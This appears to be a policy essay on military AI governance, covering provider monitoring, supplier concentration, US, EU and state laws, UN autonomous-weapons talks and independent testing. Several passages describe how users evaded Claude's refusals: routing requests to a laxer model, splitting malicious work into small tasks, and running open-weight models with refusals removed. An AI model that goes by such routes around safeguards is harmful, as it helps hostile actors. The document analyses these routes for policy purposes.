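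The case is good evidence that a central provider can detect such work, but weaker evidence that the provider can prevent it. The handbooks already existed, and banning an account does not delete the user's files. Anthropic did not identify the user or the ships, and Schuler (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* that much of the underlying information was public. Anthropic did not mention any attack that used the handbooks. It is also the only source for the story, and because it sells closed models, it benefits from examples of them working as intended.

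Other cases in the same report show how users get around a central provider. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him. A Chinese military researcher used a private model alongside Claude while building software for suppressing air defences, whose default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. A weapons team in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked offline.

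A user who wants forbidden help needs only one provider to agree. When Claude refused to help with research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, the platform's developers arranged to send such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into small tasks. If five providers each refused 90% of such requests independently, the chance that at least one would help is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), rising to 65% with ten providers. Real providers tend to refuse similar things, so the true figures are probably lower, but an open-weight model with its refusals removed would help every time.

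Central monitoring also lets private companies learn a lot about other people's wars. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls frontier laboratories "unlikely intelligence agencies". They watch some customers much more closely than others. Anthropic could see what an Iranian user asked on its public service, but not what the Pentagon asked on a classified network. Its monitoring therefore restrains small and hostile users more than the armed forces that are its official customers.

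The best number of suppliers depends on who is choosing. Three or four vetted vendors can give the Pentagon most of the protection it needs against losing access to AI. Releasing the weights of the most capable models would add little to that protection and could greatly help attackers. A small country that fears losing access to American AI has better reasons than the Pentagon to choose an open-weight model, even a weaker one. A developer cannot undo a release, so it could reduce the danger by keeping its strongest models closed until others of similar ability are common.

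| Danger | Few suppliers | Many suppliers or open weights |
|---|---|---|
| One fault misleads many commands | More likely | Less likely, if the models fail differently |
| Forces lose their model | A vendor's exit leaves a long gap | Another vendor can take over, and nobody can withdraw an open model |
| A few insiders take control of a force | They need access to one company | They need access to several |
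| Hostile users get help | Providers can detect and ban them | Users can pick the laxest provider or run a model unseen |
| Testing falls behind | Fewer versions to test | More versions, each probably tested less |
| The state goes easy on a supplier | More likely, because it is hard to replace | Less likely |
| Developers cut safety to win a race | Fewer competitors, but a large lead may alarm rival states | More competitors, each with more reason to hurry |

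### Where national laws stop

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy from 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023 was still in force in the spring of 2026. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again if machine learning changes how they operate. Senior officials must approve the weapons the directive covers before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

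The directive applies at the end of the kill chain, when a machine is about to use force. A language model that proposes targets is not a weapon, so the Pentagon can expand Maven across the department without this senior review. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply if the military used a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to break into an enemy's network without human help.

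Congress has made it harder for a defence secretary to rewrite the directive quietly. The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. A newer law also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. These notices and reports cost little and could warn lawmakers that the policy is weakening, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop the change.

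The European Union's AI Act is in force, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states wanted this exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. If a defence ministry lent a military system to civilian police, the Act would apply to that use. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must also meet the Act's requirements for such models, which include assessing severe risks from the most capable ones. An army that later buys the same model benefits somewhat from that work, but the Act does not require anyone to test the military version.

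Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

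These laws barely cover classified use. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a model's mistake led a US strike to kill hundreds of people, the law would probably not cover it as long as the operation itself was lawful. Developers can also remove material from their published documents to protect national security. No state can order the Pentagon to open a classified network, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations.

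An auditor hired under the Illinois law could therefore examine how a developer tests its models, but would need a clearance and the Pentagon's permission to see the output a model had given a targeting officer. The state laws may still help indirectly if someone at the Pentagon reads the serious flaws that developers report in their public models and checks whether the military versions have them too.

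### What the UN decision left open

On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified.

The countries did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so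 any member can block the result in 2028. Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as countries did to ban landmines in 1997, but the states that make the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did from the landmine treaty.

The negotiators have a text to build on. An expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its provisional draft from the previous December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The draft calls for limits on the types of targets a weapon may attack, how long and how widely it may operate, and how many times it may strike. It would also require that people be able to switch the weapon off and that the weapon not significantly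 change its own mission without human intervention.

The prohibition on unpredictable effects could make it hard for a military to legally justify using an AI-controlled weapon if it could not show how the weapon would behave in a given battle. But the draft contains no inspections, so governments would judge their own weapons. Much of the rest of the draft consists of things states "should" do, including testing and measures against automation bias.

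The December wording may also be stronger than the final version. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

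The rules would barely apply to decision-support systems. The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system has to do all three, so software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a binding treaty, draws a similar line in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

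The rules would clearly cover one of the weapons projects that Anthropic disrupted. Developers in Russia were building a swarm of explosive drones on which a small language model could choose targets, including people, and issue the command to detonate without human approval. The rules would not cover Maven, because an officer approves each target, even if the approval takes only 45 seconds. They also would not cover the false report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot controlled no weapon.

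An army could avoid a ban on autonomous weapons by having a person approve whatever the software proposes. The ban could even encourage this, since adding an approval button would be much easier than giving up the software. Negotiators could reduce the problem by defining what counts as human intervention, for instance by requiring that the person have time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse. Existing laws of war would still apply, and commanders would remain responsible for unlawful strikes, whatever advice they had received.

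### Reassurance or inspection

The United States has backed a broader but weaker rule, its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. The declaration is voluntary, and nobody checks whether its signatories follow it.

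Such steps, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what each side may own. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks against each other's ships. The rules gave captains less reason to mistake a manoeuvre for the start of a war. A similar agreement on AI could require states to announce large drone exercises, keep autonomous weapons away from each other's nuclear forces and use a hotline when a machine does something its owner did not intend.

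A hotline would reduce inadvertent escalation, and neither side would have to reveal how its systems work. The channel on AI safety that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September could become one. But a hotline would not restrain a state that wanted to attack.

Verified limits are stronger because they restrict what states can have and allow others to check. They need a good chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a state gains G by breaking an agreement, loses L if others catch it, and expects them to do so with probability v. It has a reason to comply if

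vL > G

If the penalty for cheating is three times the gain, inspectors must catch more than a third of violations to deter it. That is realistic for missiles, which satellites and inspectors can count. But the only difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that does not may be a software setting, which the owner could change hours after an inspection. If inspectors caught only 1% of such changes, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain.

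Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology. Private companies lead its development, and it can change a lot while diplomats negotiate. They consider confidence-building measures more suitable for now. Even established arms control is in trouble. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

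States could still begin by limiting things they can count. An agreement might cap the number of armed drones near a disputed border or ban them from a particular area. It would not reveal what software the drones ran, but it would limit the damage a faulty or hijacked swarm could do.

### Testing on classified networks

Outside testing would address opacity more directly than any of these agreements, but METR and the UK AI Security Institute mostly examine what developers choose to give them. A model on a classified network runs with its own instructions, documents and connections to other software, any of which could change its behaviour. No US law appears to require anyone outside the Pentagon and its suppliers to test the whole system.

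In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation within the Pentagon to judge whether equipment works in realistic conditions, because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 government staff, about half its previous number. The office could help test military AI independently, but with fewer people it will struggle to keep up with models that arrive every month.

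Independent oversight is possible even when the work is secret. Since the late 1980s, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an agency separate from the Department of Energy, has reviewed safety at the department's nuclear weapons plants. Its staff can examine classified work, and the board publishes safety recommendations that the energy secretary must formally accept or reject. The board cannot shut a plant itself, but it makes problems harder for the department to ignore quietly.

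A similar board for military AI would need access to the model, the software around it, the military's records and the developer's knowledge of past failures. It could test the system on old cases, including the cargo documents that misled the chatbot about the Chinese ship, and measure how often officers caught its mistakes. It could publish general findings, such as how many systems had passed, and keep exploitable weaknesses secret.

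The board would have to hire people with both security clearances and experience of frontier models, and such people are scarce and expensive. Its files would be a valuable target for spies because they would list the weaknesses of many systems. Testing would also delay some useful software. A commander could reasonably demand a quick exemption for a tool that might save lives in a current war. The board would need to review the exemption afterwards so that emergencies did not become the normal way to avoid testing.

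### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made broader proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a developer that made a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

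The waiting period is meant to reduce the risk that a company's lead will grow because each model speeds up work on its successor. It would also give testers time to find problems before a flawed model influenced another. None of these proposals is law. They also concern how companies build models, so an army could still use a thoroughly tested model carelessly.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to companies shaping rules to serve themselves instead of the public. The charge has some basis, because a compliance programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Large developers could support strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. If that left the Pentagon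 with fewer suppliers, a safety law would increase the concentration that makes some military risks worse.

Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold. The charge also fits some of Amodei's proposals poorly, because a waiting period would apply to Anthropic's own strongest models and outside evaluators could publish findings that embarrass it. A proposal can be good policy even if the person making it would profit, so Congress would do better to judge each requirement by its effects.

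The waiting period has a more serious drawback in the rivalry with China. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both advance at the same pace. If only the American company has to wait, and makes no progress while waiting, two 90-day delays would erase its lead. In practice, its researchers could keep working with older models, so the loss would be smaller. The order among American competitors would stay roughly the same, because the law would make each of them wait at the same point.

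A government power to block training would need its own limits, because the government also buys AI for its armed forces. An administration could threaten to block a company's next model in another dispute like the one with Anthropic. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the power to an agency that buys no AI for the armed forces, defining the risks that justify a block, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court.
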